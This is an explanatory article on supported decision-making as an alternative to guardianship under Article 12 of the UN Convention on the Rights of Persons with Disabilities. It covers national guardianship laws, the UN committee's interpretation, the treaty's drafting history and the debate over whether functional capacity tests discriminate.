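# Supported decision-making under Article 12 of the UN disability convention as an alternative to guardianship

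## Guardianship, legal capacity and where the idea of support came from

Supported decision-making is a way for adults with disabilities to make legally valid decisions with other people's help. A supporter might explain a lease in plain words, talk through what it would cost each month, or pass the answer on to the landlord, but the disabled person decides. Its advocates propose it as an alternative to guardianship, under which a court gives somebody else the power to decide for an adult. The dispute over whether it should replace guardianship is mainly about what Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Convention), adopted in 2006 and in force since 2008, requires. Under Article 12, disabled adults have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. The committee of 18 experts that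 monitors the Convention (the Committee) reads this as a duty to abolish guardianship, but many governments, courts and scholars disagree.

### What a guardianship order does

Guardianship is also called conservatorship, wardship or interdiction, and its details vary by country. In Florida, for example, under the Florida Statutes' *Procedures to determine incapacity* (2024), a case begins when somebody petitions a court to find an adult incapacitated. The adult must receive the papers and have them read aloud. The court appoints a lawyer for the adult, but the adult may choose a different one. Within five days of the petition, the court also appoints a committee of three examiners, at least one of them a psychiatrist or other physician. Each examiner must see the adult and report in writing on the adult's ability to exercise particular rights, including the rights to marry, vote, make contracts,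 manage property, choose a home and consent to medical treatment.

If most of the examiners find no incapacity of any kind, the judge must dismiss the petition. Otherwise the judge holds a hearing, where the evidence of incapacity must be "clear and convincing", a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases. If the judge finds the person incapacitated, the judge issues an order naming each right the person cannot exercise, and the person keeps all other rights. Before appointing a guardian, the judge must consider whether a less restrictive option would be enough, such as a power of attorney (a document in which the person has already authorised somebody to act for them). The person pays the examiners' and appointed lawyer's fees from their own property, unless they are too poor to do so.

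A person under guardianship can lose two kinds of rights, which the Florida Statutes' *Rights of persons determined incapacitated* (2023) list separately. A judge can transfer some rights to the guardian, who then signs contracts, brings and defends lawsuits, manages or sells property, chooses where the person lives and makes health care decisions. Other rights, including voting, marrying, driving, travelling and looking for work, lapse while the order stands, and nobody can exercise them for the person. A person who has lost the right to contract also needs a court's approval to marry, even if the judge left the right to marry alone. In *Smith v. Smith* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a marriage without that approval is invalid, though the couple may still ask for it after the wedding.

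Guardians' powers are also limited. A Florida guardian needs specific authority from the court before consenting to the sterilisation of the ward (the person under guardianship) or filing for the ward's divorce. The ward or another interested person can ask the court to restore the ward's rights through a document called a suggestion of capacity, as the advocacy organisation Disability Rights Florida explains in *Restoration of Rights*.

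Lawyers distinguish plenary guardianship from partial, or limited, guardianship. Under the Florida Statutes' *Definitions* (2025), a plenary guardian exercises all the rights that a court can delegate, while a limited guardian exercises only those specified in the court order. For example, a limited guardian might control a person's investments but have no say in where that person lives.

Many countries' laws provide for partial forms of guardianship, but courts may still use the fullest form more often, as they do in Japan. At the end of December 2025, 259,901 people were in the Japanese adult guardianship system, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's overview of the system, *成年後見制度の現状* (2026). About 70 per cent of them, 180,828 people, were under the fullest form, in which the guardian can act in all legal matters concerning the person's property and can cancel any transaction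 beyond everyday ones. Under the two narrower forms, 58,162 people had a curator, whose consent they needed for major acts such as borrowing money, and 18,078 had an assistant with powers over particular acts that a court had selected. The remaining 2,833 had chosen a representative in advance, by notarised contract.

Under the law behind those figures, the arrangement ends only if the person's decision-making ability recovers. Critics complained that guardians kept control of daily spending when the original request concerned only an inheritance, according to Kyodo's *Japan moves to end lifetime adult guardianship*. Japan's parliament voted in June 2026 to change this. The new law merges the three court-ordered types into a single kind of assistant whose powers a court will set case by case, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*. Jiji Press' *成年後見、終身利用を見直し*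 reports that the law must take effect within two and a half years. The United States has no comparable count. Most states lack basic information on how many adults are under guardianship, and the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* uses an estimate of 1.3 million open cases in 2016.

### Owning a house without being able to sell it

Legal capacity has two parts. Legal standing is the ability to hold rights and duties, and legal agency is the ability to exercise them with legal effect. Catalina Devandas Aguilar, then the UN's independent expert on disability rights, uses this division in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2017).

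Suppose a widow under plenary guardianship owns the house she lives in. She remains its owner, can inherit a second house, and would owe the taxes on both, so her standing is intact. But she has lost her agency over the house. If she signs a contract of sale, her signature does not validly sell it. Only her guardian can do that, in her name and perhaps against her wishes.

This gap between owning property and being able to sell it is one of the reasons families and officials go to court. Japanese courts closed 42,674 guardianship cases in 2025. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare records the disposal of real estate as a main reason for applying in 36.3 per cent of them, and managing or closing bank accounts in 93.4 per cent.

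Confusing standing with agency can make a treaty look much less demanding than it is. When Sweden ratified the Convention, the government's papers translated "legal capacity" as *rättskapacitet*, a Swedish term that covers only standing, such as being able to own a house. It was already accepted in Sweden that disabled adults had this. Fridström Montoya (2019), in *Supported Decision-Making in Swedish Law*, suggests that failing to recognise the wider meaning may explain why the government concluded that its rules on representatives for adults needed no change.

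A person can also lose agency without being under a court order. Devandas Aguilar observed in her report to the UN Human Rights Council that people commonly assume that disabled adults have no legal capacity, or that a third person must validate what they do. If a bank clerk will deal only with a customer's sister, the customer cannot make the transaction themselves, just as if they were under a guardianship order, but they have no order to appeal.

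Mental capacity is distinct from legal capacity. In *Defining Legal Personhood*, Arstein-Kerslake (2024) reserves the term "mental capacity" for decision-making skills. These vary between people, and in the same person they vary with the decision and the circumstances. Somebody with a high fever, for example, may be unable to follow a mortgage offer but read it without trouble a few days later. Legal capacity is the law's recognition of a person's standing and agency, and a person can have decision-making skills but lack this recognition. Under the old doctrine of coverture, a woman lost much of her legal personality when she married, however well she understood contracts. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, called the result "civil death".

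*Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in an Oxford commentary on the Convention (CRPD), notes that almost all legal systems make legal capacity depend on some version of mental capacity. Much of the argument over guardianship is about whether they should. In Arstein-Kerslake's view, weak decision-making skills are relevant to legal capacity only because they may mean a person needs support. Defenders of guardianship think that below some level of skill it makes no sense, and may be dangerous, to treat a person's signature as a decision.

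### Diagnosis, bad choices and failed tests

Laws have removed legal capacity on three grounds, which scholars call status, outcome and function. Under the status approach, a person loses capacity because of their status alone, such as having a certain diagnosis or being detained in a psychiatric hospital. Under the outcome approach, an official or judge treats a choice they consider unreasonable as proof of incapacity. Under the functional approach, the test is whether the person can go through the mental steps that a particular decision requires.

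Status, outcome and functional tests can lead to different results for the same person. Imagine a man with schizophrenia who wants to give half his savings to his church. A status test that covers his diagnosis bars him without anyone considering the gift itself. An outcome test bars him if the judge thinks the gift is foolish. Under a functional test, he may go ahead if he understands that the money will be gone, can keep that in mind and can weigh it against his need to pay next year's rent.

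The best-known functional test is in the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales. Under the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Failing any one of the four is enough. Ontario's test, described in the Law Commission of Ontario's final report on the province's capacity laws, is whether a person is able to understand the relevant information and appreciate the consequences of the decision. Because the test concerns the ability to understand, a person can pass even if a communication barrier has kept them from understanding a particular proposal.

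Functional tests have spread because they look fairer than the older grounds. An assessor is supposed to examine how the person decides, not the merits of the choice, and a finding about one decision need not affect any other. In practice, the older grounds tend to return. The English Act applies only if an "impairment or disturbance" of the mind or brain causes the inability, which is close to a status requirement. *Article 12 CRPD* explains that the Act's framers added this condition because they thought the functional test too hard to define and apply without it. Florida's order must be based on what the person can and cannot do, but its examiners must also provide a diagnosis where possible. The Committee rejects functional tests as discriminatory, along with the older grounds, in General Comment No. 1, its 2014 interpretation of Article 12.

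### Sweden, Canada and the Convention

For most of the twentieth century, reformers tried to improve guardianship. A 1971 UN declaration on people with intellectual disabilities presented having a guardian as a right, to protect the person's well-being and interests. UN principles on mental illness, adopted in 1991, required a fair hearing by an independent tribunal before anyone lost legal capacity. Florida's lawyers, examiners and evidence rules belong to the same tradition. Critics quoted in *Article 12 CRPD* called this tradition "an ever more perfect and safeguarded process of loss".

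Sweden abolished guardianship for adults in 1989, and its courts no longer declare adults legally incapable in all matters. They can instead appoint two kinds of representative. A *god man* (literally "good man", though women can also serve) can act in the person's name but generally needs the person's consent for each legal act, and the appointment does not reduce the person's formal legal capacity. The widow with the house could have a good man and still sell the house herself. A court can appoint an administrator, or *förvaltare*, without the person's consent, and the person then loses the power to act in the matters the appointment covers. Neither representative may vote, marry, make a will or consent to medical treatment for the person.

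On Fridström Montoya's account, the reform abolished the general finding of incapacity but left much decision-making on other people's behalf in place. The consent rule for good men has an exception for people who cannot consent, and as of 2019 Swedish law had no guidelines for deciding who those people are. Good men also had to act in the person's best interest, which is the standard for a guardian. An amending act, published in Svensk författningssamling as *SFS 2026:490* (2026), has since revised the chapter on these representatives, but both kinds remain.

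A good man is still a representative, who acts for another person. The idea of a supporter, who helps but acquires no power to decide, owes more to Canada. In the 1990s the community living movement there, formed by people with intellectual disabilities, their families and the associations that had campaigned to close institutions, began to press for an alternative to guardianship called supported decision-making. The movement argued that most adults rely on others for large decisions, asking a spouse, a friend who knows about cars or an accountant, and that nobody takes this as evidence that they are incapable. It asked why a person with an intellectual disability who relied on a trusted circle should be treated differently. British Columbia put part of the idea into a statute in 1996.

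From early on, "supported decision-making" had two meanings, and the Law Commission of Ontario heard both when it consulted the public on reform. To some people, it meant one option among several, to be used before guardianship. Guardianship would remain a last resort for those whose needs are too complex for anything less restrictive, and a test of capacity would still separate the two. To others, it meant replacing guardianship and recognizing everybody's legal capacity in all circumstances. The commission also heard from people who wanted no supported decision-making in Ontario law.

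Inclusion International, an organisation of people with intellectual disabilities and their families, took the second position to the UN and called for the abolition of "paternalistic guardianship laws". Governments and disability organisations negotiated the Convention between 2002 and 2006, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2006. Article 12 includes both the equal legal capacity and the access to support that the campaigners had asked for, and it does not use the word "guardianship".

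## What Article 12 requires

Article 12 has five short paragraphs. The International Disability Alliance, a global network of disabled people's organisations, reprints them in full at the start of *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025), which collects the Committee's findings on individual countries. None of the five paragraphs defines support or mentions mental capacity, so a state's obligations under them depend heavily on interpretation. The Committee set out its interpretation in *General comment No. 1* (2014), which is not binding law, but the Committee applies it when it reviews a state's record.

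### The five paragraphs

In the first paragraph, states "reaffirm" that disabled people have the right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already included this right before the convention was adopted in 2006. Without it, a person has no legal standing. A state must, for instance, register a disabled child's birth and let a disabled adult apply for a passport or join the electoral roll. The Committee notes that disabled children are disproportionately likely to go unregistered, which can leave them without citizenship or health care. Under the Covenant, governments cannot suspend the right even in a public emergency, and the Committee concludes that no circumstances justify limiting it.

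The second paragraph requires states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". The Committee takes this to include agency as well as standing, so the widow under guardianship would have to be able to sell her house as well as own it. The Committee accepts that a state may limit the legal capacity of bankrupts or convicted criminals, if the same rules apply to disabled people as to everyone else. Disabled children are compared with other children, so a state need not let a disabled ten-year-old sign a lease.

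The third paragraph creates the duty to provide supported decision-making, though it does not use that phrase. States must take "appropriate measures" to give disabled people access to "the support they may require in exercising their legal capacity". Because the duty falls on the state, a government cannot simply assume that families will help. The paragraph does not specify what form the support must take. The Committee's examples include a trusted person who helps with certain decisions, sign language interpreters and bank documents in an understandable format. Another is advance planning, in which people record what they want for a time when they may be unable to say so. Nobody has to accept support, and the Committee points out that some disabled people want only recognition of their legal capacity and no help in using it.

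The fourth paragraph of Article 12 requires states to provide safeguards against abuse in "all measures that relate to the exercise of legal capacity". These measures must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, and suit the person's circumstances. They must last for the shortest possible time and be regularly reviewed by a court or another independent and impartial authority. The more a measure affects someone's rights and interests, the stronger the safeguards must be.

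The Committee reads all of Article 12(4) as a description of safeguards for support. The main purpose of these safeguards is to make sure that others respect what the person wants. They must also protect against undue influence. For example, if a man's nephew helps him decide whether to sell a farm that the nephew expects to inherit, the state would need a way to detect the nephew's conflict of interest. This protection must still leave people free to take risks and make mistakes.

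The fifth paragraph requires states to ensure disabled people's equal right to own and inherit property, control their finances and obtain loans, mortgages and other credit. States must also ensure that no one arbitrarily deprives them of their property.

### Legal capacity without a test

The Committee wrote General Comment No. 1 because it had found a "general misunderstanding" of Article 12 duties in states' first reports. Most of the reports treated legal capacity as dependent on mental capacity. According to the Committee, all people have legal standing and legal agency "simply by virtue of being human", and a state must recognise both together. A state therefore cannot take away a person's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, a foolish choice or a test result.

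One of the Committee's two reasons specific to rejecting functional tests is that states apply them in a discriminatory way. A man who has gambled away two months' salary can usually borrow against his house without showing that he has weighed the consequences, while a man with an intellectual disability may have to pass a test to get a much smaller loan. Formally extending the test to everyone might not solve the problem, because the Convention's definition of discrimination covers rules whose effect is to deny disabled people equal rights, whatever their purpose. A test that never mentioned impairment could therefore still breach Article 12 if most of the people who failed it were disabled.

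The other reason is that a functional test "presumes to be able to accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind", and somebody who fails it then loses a core human right. The Committee holds that what counts as mental capacity depends on social and political conditions, as do the professions that assess it, and denies that capacity is an objective, scientific fact.

The Committee's conclusion depends on the claim that legal capacity belongs to everybody. The Committee says that states may not use "perceived or actual deficits in mental capacity" to justify denying legal capacity, so it would reject even a test that was always accurate. It also raises doubts about testing, but cites no research on how often assessors disagree or make mistakes. Those doubts alone would not lead a reader to the Committee's conclusion if the reader rejects the claim that everybody has legal capacity.

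The Committee applies the same claim well beyond guardianship. It calls on states to abolish mental health laws that permit forced treatment, and to stop allowing anyone else to consent to treatment on a disabled person's behalf. It objects to laws that give the director of an institution the legal capacity of its residents. It also holds that a person's decision-making ability cannot justify keeping them from voting, standing for election or serving on a jury.

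### What a system of support must include

The Committee says that support "should never amount to substitute decision-making" and that a state must both create a system of support and abolish guardianship. This rules out the more modest meaning of supported decision-making, in which support is tried first and guardianship remains available.

The Committee then lists nine features that every system of support should have:

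- Everyone can get support, including people who need a great deal of it.
- All support, however intensive, follows the person's will and preferences and not somebody else's view of their best interests.
- An unusual way of communicating is no barrier to support, even if very few people understand it.
- The law recognises supporters whom the person has formally chosen, and the state helps isolated people to find support. Third parties can check who a supporter is, and can challenge a supporter who they believe is going against the person's wishes.
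- Support costs the person little or nothing.
- Having support is never a reason to limit the person's other rights, such as the right to vote, marry, raise children or consent to medical treatment.
- The person can refuse support, and can end or change the arrangement at any time.
- Safeguards cover every process connected with legal capacity and support, and aim to ensure respect for the person's will and preferences.
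- Nobody has to undergo a mental capacity assessment to get support. States need new, non-discriminatory ways of judging how much support a person needs.

Some of these requirements are hard to satisfy together. For example, a woman who communicates through small eye movements that only her sister and one care worker can follow is entitled to support, and she may well choose her sister to provide it. A bank that doubts the sister's account of what the woman wants must have a way to challenge it. But because the care worker is the only other person who can read the signals, whoever hears the challenge may find it very difficult to settle.

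The Committee classes equality before the law as a civil and political right, which applies from the moment a state ratifies the Convention. States therefore may not introduce Article 12 gradually as their resources allow, as they may with some other rights. In practice, the Committee asks for slightly less than this suggests. On ratifying, a state must "immediately begin taking steps" that are deliberate and well planned, and must involve disabled people and their organisations in them. A government would not necessarily be in breach if it had no trained supporters in its first month, but it would be if it put off all reform until its budget improved.

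States cannot withhold support because of its cost either. The Committee contrasts support with reasonable accommodation, meaning adjustments for a particular person, such as making a courthouse accessible to somebody who uses a wheelchair. A state can refuse an adjustment that would impose a disproportionate or undue burden, but it cannot refuse support to exercise legal capacity on that ground, because its obligation to provide access to that support is "absolute". Devandas Aguilar is less strict in her report to the UN Human Rights Council, which says that states must make support available at little or no cost "to the maximum extent of their available resources". This is close to the Convention's wording for the rights that states may phase in.

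### From "and" to "or"

The scope of a duty to abolish substitute decision-making depends on how the term is defined. In paragraph 27 of General Comment No. 1, the Committee described such regimes as having three characteristics. The law removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for a single decision. Somebody other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will. The decision-maker acts on what they believe to be in the person's objective best interests, rather than on the person's own will and preferences.

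The 2014 text joined these characteristics with "and", which implied that a regime needed all three to meet the definition. Devandas Aguilar combined them in the same way in her report to the UN Human Rights Council, dated 12 December 2017. About six weeks later the Committee issued a correction, *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018), which replaced "and" with "or", so any one of the three is now enough. The correction contains only the reissued paragraph and gives no reason for the change.

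Suppose a court appoints a representative for a retired teacher with dementia, although she tells the judge she does not want one. Under her country's law, she keeps her full legal capacity and can still sign contracts herself. The representative must follow her wishes, whether or not he thinks they are sensible. When her lease runs out, she says she wants to stay in her flat, so he renews the lease in her name, although he would have preferred her to move somewhere without stairs.

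This law does not remove the teacher's legal capacity, and the representative does not decide according to her best interests, but the court imposed him on her. That alone did not make the arrangement substitute decision-making under the 2014 wording, but it does under the 2018 wording, so the state must abolish the arrangement even though the representative did exactly as she asked. If the teacher had chosen the same man herself and could dismiss him whenever she liked, none of the three characteristics would be present.

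The Swedish good man is a real example of the same kind. The 2014 definition did not cover him because his appointment left the person's legal capacity intact. Under the 2018 wording, his duty to act in the person's best interest, which was still in force in 2019, was enough to include him.

The correction also closed a gap between the definitions of support and substitution. Devandas Aguilar had described support as the reverse of substitution on each point: the person never loses legal capacity, nobody can impose a supporter, and the supporter follows the person's will and preferences. Under the old definition, an arrangement with only one or two of the forbidden characteristics was neither support nor substitution, so a state could have argued that it was free to keep the arrangement. With "or", a state must abolish any arrangement that has even one of the three.

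Narrowing a guardian's powers does not make guardianship comply with Article 12. A limited guardian in Florida who controls only a person's investments still makes decisions that the person has lost the legal power to make. Devandas Aguilar found that many countries had restricted guardianship to certain matters, made it a last resort, or added regular reviews and rights of appeal. She called the abolition of plenary guardianship an important step, but concluded that all these reforms fell short of Article 12.

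Powers of attorney are a less obvious problem, because somebody who chooses her own attorney and tells him to follow her wishes seems to avoid all three characteristics. But the Committee also says that the person should decide when an advance instruction takes effect, and that this should not depend on an assessment that she lacks mental capacity. According to Devandas Aguilar, advance instructions in most countries take effect only once somebody has declared the person legally incapacitated.

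### What the Committee tells states

The Convention had 193 parties by March 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session* (2026). Each must report periodically to the Committee, which normally questions a government delegation and then publishes "concluding observations", a list of concerns and recommendations. The International Disability Alliance has collected the passages on Article 12 from more than 140 of these reviews, held between 2010 and 2025. The passages from recent years are nearly uniform.

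In 2025, for example, the Committee reviewed North Korea, where people with disabilities "in physical function" must carry out civil legal acts through their parents or guardians. It recommended replacing guardianship and all other forms of substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. The Committee had given Germany much the same advice in 2023, even though Germany had rewritten its guardianship law in 2021.

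The Committee was slightly more positive about Austria in its 2023 review. It noted that the government had worked closely with disabled people's organisations on the Protection of Adults Act of 2018. It still objected to "significant remaining elements" of substitute decision-making, the high number of people with legal representatives, and the lack of community services offering support. It told Austria to repeal the remaining elements of substitute decision-making.

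The Committee has applied its definition even to countries that had reformed their laws. Belgium had changed its law to give assistance precedence over representation, but in 2024 the Committee objected that judges could still select administrators for disabled people. Andorra had abolished guardianship, but in 2023 the Committee criticised it for keeping a "curatorship" that courts could establish for people who "require this kind of support". Part of the problem in both countries was that a court could make the appointment, as it would for the retired teacher.

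An arrangement that a government calls support may still not comply with Article 12. Israel has a legal role of decision-making supporter, but the Committee found in 2023 that courts appointed supporters according to the person's best interests. Supporters were also few, with about 1,500 in May 2023 compared with 70,843 guardianship orders in 2022. In 2024, the Committee treated "patronage", a form of assistance in Azerbaijan, as substitute decision-making presented as support.

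Other laws can also weaken reforms. Costa Rica abolished guardianship in a 2016 law, which Devandas Aguilar had welcomed as a significant development. By 2024, according to the Committee, later legislation had repealed the law's article recognising disabled people's legal capacity. A 2023 mental health law had also described the "guarantor", who is supposed to help people exercise their rights, in terms close to those of the old guardian. British Columbia adopted supported decision-making early, but its Mental Health Act overrides it by deeming patients to have consented to treatment. The Committee objected to the Act in its 2025 review of Canada.

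The Committee has also applied its standard to agreements between countries. In March 2025 it adopted its *Concluding observations on the combined second and third periodic reports* (2025) of the European Union. The International Disability Alliance's compilation records that the Committee urged the EU to stop work on authorising member states to join or remain in the Hague Convention of 2000 on the protection of adults. The Committee objected that countries would then recognise one another's guardianship orders.

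The Committee insists that states have immediate duties, but it also advises them on what to do until they have replaced guardianship. In 2024 it told Kazakhstan to review existing guardianships systematically until supported decision-making was in place, and to help people regain their legal capacity. It told Belgium to give its overworked justices of the peace the resources to decide each case individually until the country abolished substitute decision-making. The Committee evidently expects guardianship to continue for a while in both countries, although it has told them to end it.

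UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary* (2026) reports that the Committee adopted observations on Chile, Lithuania, Qatar, Slovakia and Sri Lanka in August 2026. At the same session, Awa Dabo, the UN's Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, called the legal capacity reforms in Peru, Colombia, Costa Rica and Spain "first steps".

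Disability Insider's *UN disability rights committee publishes findings on 5 nations* summarizes the new findings on legal capacity. Chilean courts can still declare disabled people legally incapable, which the government still regards as a way to protect them. The UN Committee called for this power to be abolished. In Slovakia, the Committee objected to a draft civil code that would keep both restrictions on legal capacity and the best-interest principle, and called for an end to compulsory management of disabled people's finances.

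Lithuania has been slow to replace guardianship. The Committee's *Concluding observations on the initial report of Lithuania* (April 2016) recommended that the country repeal its laws on guardianship and trusteeship for disabled adults and replace them with supported decision-making. Ten years later, according to Disability Insider, full and partial restrictions on legal capacity still affected thousands of people, and a pilot of supported decision-making was running in only a few regions. The Committee asked Lithuania to turn the pilot into a permanent national service and to review existing guardianship decisions so that people could regain full legal capacity. It also warned against a reformed model of guardianship that would reproduce the current one.

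## Does the treaty forbid all guardianship?

The Committee tells every state it reviews to end guardianship, but Article 12 neither expressly bans guardianship nor expressly permits it. The negotiators could not agree on either, so they adopted wording that both sides could accept. A critic of the Committee can therefore agree that disabled adults have equal legal capacity and still argue that a state may, as a last resort, let somebody else decide for them.

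### How the text came to be silent

Governments negotiated the Convention over eight sessions of a temporary UN committee. At the first session, disability organisations and their allies formed the International Disability Caucus, which argued out its differences in private and presented governments with a single position. According to *Article 12 CRPD*, Inclusion International and the World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry were especially prominent in the talks on legal capacity. People with dementia had little presence, although they may be the main group that Article 12 affects in industrialised countries.

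In 2004 a working group of governments and disability organisations produced a first draft of the treaty. The draft recognised disabled people's full legal capacity and required states to help them use it. It also provided for a legal procedure, with safeguards, for taking "relevant decisions". In a footnote, the group limited this procedure to exceptional circumstances and asked how best to protect disabled people "who cannot exercise their legal capacity".

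Canada then proposed a more explicit exception. If an independent authority found that a person could not exercise legal capacity even with support, it could appoint a personal representative to exercise it for them. Many governments backed this, but the caucus opposed it and offered its own text, which had no procedure for restricting anyone's legal capacity. It also required support to respect the person's "will and preferences", a phrase that remains in Article 12(4).

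In January 2006 the chair asked the caucus whether there were "extreme cases" in which somebody needed a guardian. Its representative answered that support ranges "from zero to 100 per cent". The chair asked whether 100 per cent support was in fact substitute decision-making. The representative replied that the caucus did not want to legitimise guardianship, and that a need for 100 per cent support would fall to 99 per cent, then 98, and so on.

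That reply left out people whose need for support never falls. The caucus counted help as support even if a person could not express a choice, as long as the person stayed "at the center of the discourse". But in practice somebody else then has to choose. So the disagreement was partly about what to call the arrangement and partly about what rules should bind whoever chooses.

Late in the talks, the draft still contained a disputed paragraph on personal representatives. Some governments wanted to keep it so that guardianship would at least have safeguards, but the caucus said it would reinforce "the traditional abusive systems". Canada now suggested that the Convention say nothing about whether substitute decision-making was allowed, and the caucus and many governments agreed. Other governments still wanted it explicitly allowed.

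To break the deadlock, a group of states merged safeguards written for guardianship with safeguards written for support into what became Article 12(4). Amita Dhanda, who took part in the negotiations and favours abolishing guardianship, compared the paragraph to a periscope, built "so that each person could see what they desired".

At the final session in 2006, a footnote that nobody had discussed appeared in the agreed text. It defined "legal capacity" in Arabic, Chinese and Russian as "legal capacity for rights" and not "legal capacity to act". Under that definition, the widow with the house would have the right to own it but not to sell it. Disability organisations objected, as did diplomats and lawyers, who had never seen such a footnote in an agreement of this kind. The negotiators removed it. When journalists asked the chair about it that December, he said that any nuances in translation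 would be worked out over time and depend on what states did.

### The declarations of Canada, Australia and Poland

To protect their existing laws, eight states made declarations when they ratified the Convention: Canada, the Netherlands, Australia, Poland, Egypt, Estonia, Singapore and Norway. Each said it understood Article 12 to permit substitute decision-making, guardianship or the removal of legal capacity. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *International context* explains that a state uses an interpretative declaration to say how it understands a treaty's provisions. A reservation goes further and excludes or changes a provision's legal effect on that state.

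Canada made both a declaration and a reservation when it ratified the convention in March 2010, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database. *Declaration and reservation made upon ratification* recognises that disabled people "are presumed to have" legal capacity on an equal basis with others, whereas Article 12(2) uses the word "enjoy". A court can find that a presumption does not hold in a particular case, so Canada's wording leaves room for findings of incapacity. Canada then declares that Article 12 permits substitute decision-making "in appropriate circumstances". In case that interpretation is wrong, it reserves the right to continue the practice with safeguards. It also reserves the right not to have an independent authority regularly review every such measure.

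*Canada Should Retain Its Reservation on the United Nation’s Convention* calls the reservation "prescient" because the Committee later adopted the interpretation that Canada had guarded against. But the reservation is weak evidence for either side. It suggests that Canada's government thought a court or UN body might read Article 12 as a ban on guardianship, and a cautious lawyer would guard against that reading even if it were unlikely.

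Australia's declaration, reprinted in *Reservations and Declarations*, is narrower. It accepts arrangements for making decisions on a person's behalf only if they are necessary, "as a last resort and subject to safeguards". The Australian Law Reform Commission later recommended withdrawing the declaration, which it blamed on "conceptual confusion that is impeding reform". But the commission did not favour a complete ban, and would have let a representative override a person's will and preferences where necessary to prevent harm.

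Poland's declaration protects a more drastic practice, in which courts remove an adult's legal capacity entirely. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Human Rights Report 2024* (2024) lists Poland among the 12 EU countries that still allow this.

In 2025 the CRPD Committee invited Canada to withdraw both its declaration and its reservation. It said that reservations seriously curtailing equal recognition before the law "may well be deemed against the object and purpose of the Convention". The Convention does not permit reservations incompatible with its object and purpose, so the Committee implied that Canada's might be invalid.

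### What the wording and the record can prove

The legal case for permitting some guardianship starts from the principle that a treaty binds states only to what they agreed. The governments did not agree to a ban, and most of those that spoke about exceptional cases wanted to keep substitute decision-making in such cases. The time limits and regular reviews in Article 12(4) also make more sense for a guardian's power than for support such as a sister explaining a lease, which nobody would want to end as soon as possible.

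Wayne Martin and others at the Essex Autonomy Project, a British research group, concluded in 2016 that the drafting record does not support the claim that the drafters intended to abolish substitute decision-making. They added that no state's representative had explicitly called for abolition. *Article 12 CRPD* qualifies this by noting that Mexico and Lebanon both argued against surrogate decision-making in 2004. However, two governments are not enough to show a common intention.

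The drafting record does not show that governments shared an intention to permit guardianship either. They considered a paragraph on personal representatives and dropped it. Anyone who treats the absence of a ban as evidence for guardianship should also treat the removal of that paragraph as evidence against it. The drafting history shows only that the governments chose to leave the question open.

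Abolitionists rely mainly on the guarantee of equal legal capacity in Article 12(2). They argue that guardianship takes that capacity away, and that the safeguards in Article 12(4) cannot authorise what Article 12(2) forbids. Tina Minkowitz, who represented the World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry in the working group, gives Article 12(2) precedence in *CRPD Article 12 and the Alternative to Functional Capacity* and openly describes "setting aside aspects of the safeguards provision" that do not fit. She defends this by appealing to the Convention's purpose and to what disability organisations contributed to the drafting. Dhanda likewise concedes that the text does not prohibit substitute decision-making, but she thinks it should be read together with the advocacy that produced it.

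Government practice since ratification does not settle whether Article 12 forbids all guardianship. The European Disability Forum found that no EU member state fully complies with the article. Twelve countries allow full removal of legal capacity, nine allow only partial removal, and six have nearly abolished the practice but keep exceptions. Under the general rules for interpreting treaties, later practice counts if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. A state that keeps guardianship may believe Article 12 allows it, or may be slow to comply.

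Finland ratified the convention in 2016, two years after General Comment No. 1, and its government said explicitly that the country's guardianship legislation needed no amendment.

If Article 12(2) is the strongest ground for abolishing guardianship, the case for abolition depends heavily on what "on an equal basis with others" means. A state that limited everyone's legal capacity by the same rule could claim to have met that standard.

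### Would a test for everybody discriminate?

Defenders of functional tests make exactly this claim. John Dawson, in a 2015 article on mental health laws, is one of several scholars whom *Article 12 CRPD* cites for the view that a functional test can be non-discriminatory if it does not depend on a diagnosis. The argument has three premises:

- A law discriminates if it treats disabled people worse than others because of their disability.
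- A functional test concerns only whether somebody can make a particular decision at a particular time.
- People without disabilities can also fail.

To support the third premise, Anna Nilsson cites pain and fever, and Martin cites "someone who has had too much to drink on a Saturday night". George Szmukler and two co-authors describe a patient made delirious by a bad reaction to heart medication, whom doctors may then treat without consent.

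This argument does not justify the English Mental Capacity Act as it stands, because the Act requires an "impairment or disturbance" of the mind or brain. Martin and his colleagues, who defend functional tests, are among those who regard this requirement as direct discrimination.

The first reply is that these are the wrong comparisons. The man who was drunk on Saturday can sign documents again on Sunday, whereas the measures that worry abolitionists, such as guardianship, institutions, forced psychiatric treatment and sterilisation, can shape the rest of a person's life. Better comparisons are difficult to find because hardly anybody without a disability undergoes these measures. An abolitionist could cite that as evidence of how unequal the system is, while a defender might say that few other adults are unable to make decisions for years at a time.

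A stronger reply is that functional tests discriminate in effect. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake argued in 2014 that a person's mental impairment "plays a major role in the determination" of functional capacity, whatever the test's wording. *Article 12 CRPD* gives two reasons to expect disabled people to fail more often than others. One is that they are more likely to be tested. Suppose two women each plan to lend their savings to a new boyfriend. One lives alone and tells nobody. The other lives in supported housing, where a care worker who helps with her bank statements reports the plan, so only she has to show that she understands it.

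The other reason would apply even if officials tested everybody, for example before every wedding. Psychologists developed functional tests from clinical tools that assess whether patients can consent to treatment. The tests detect kinds of thinking that are more common in certain groups of patients, so most of the people who failed would still be disabled.

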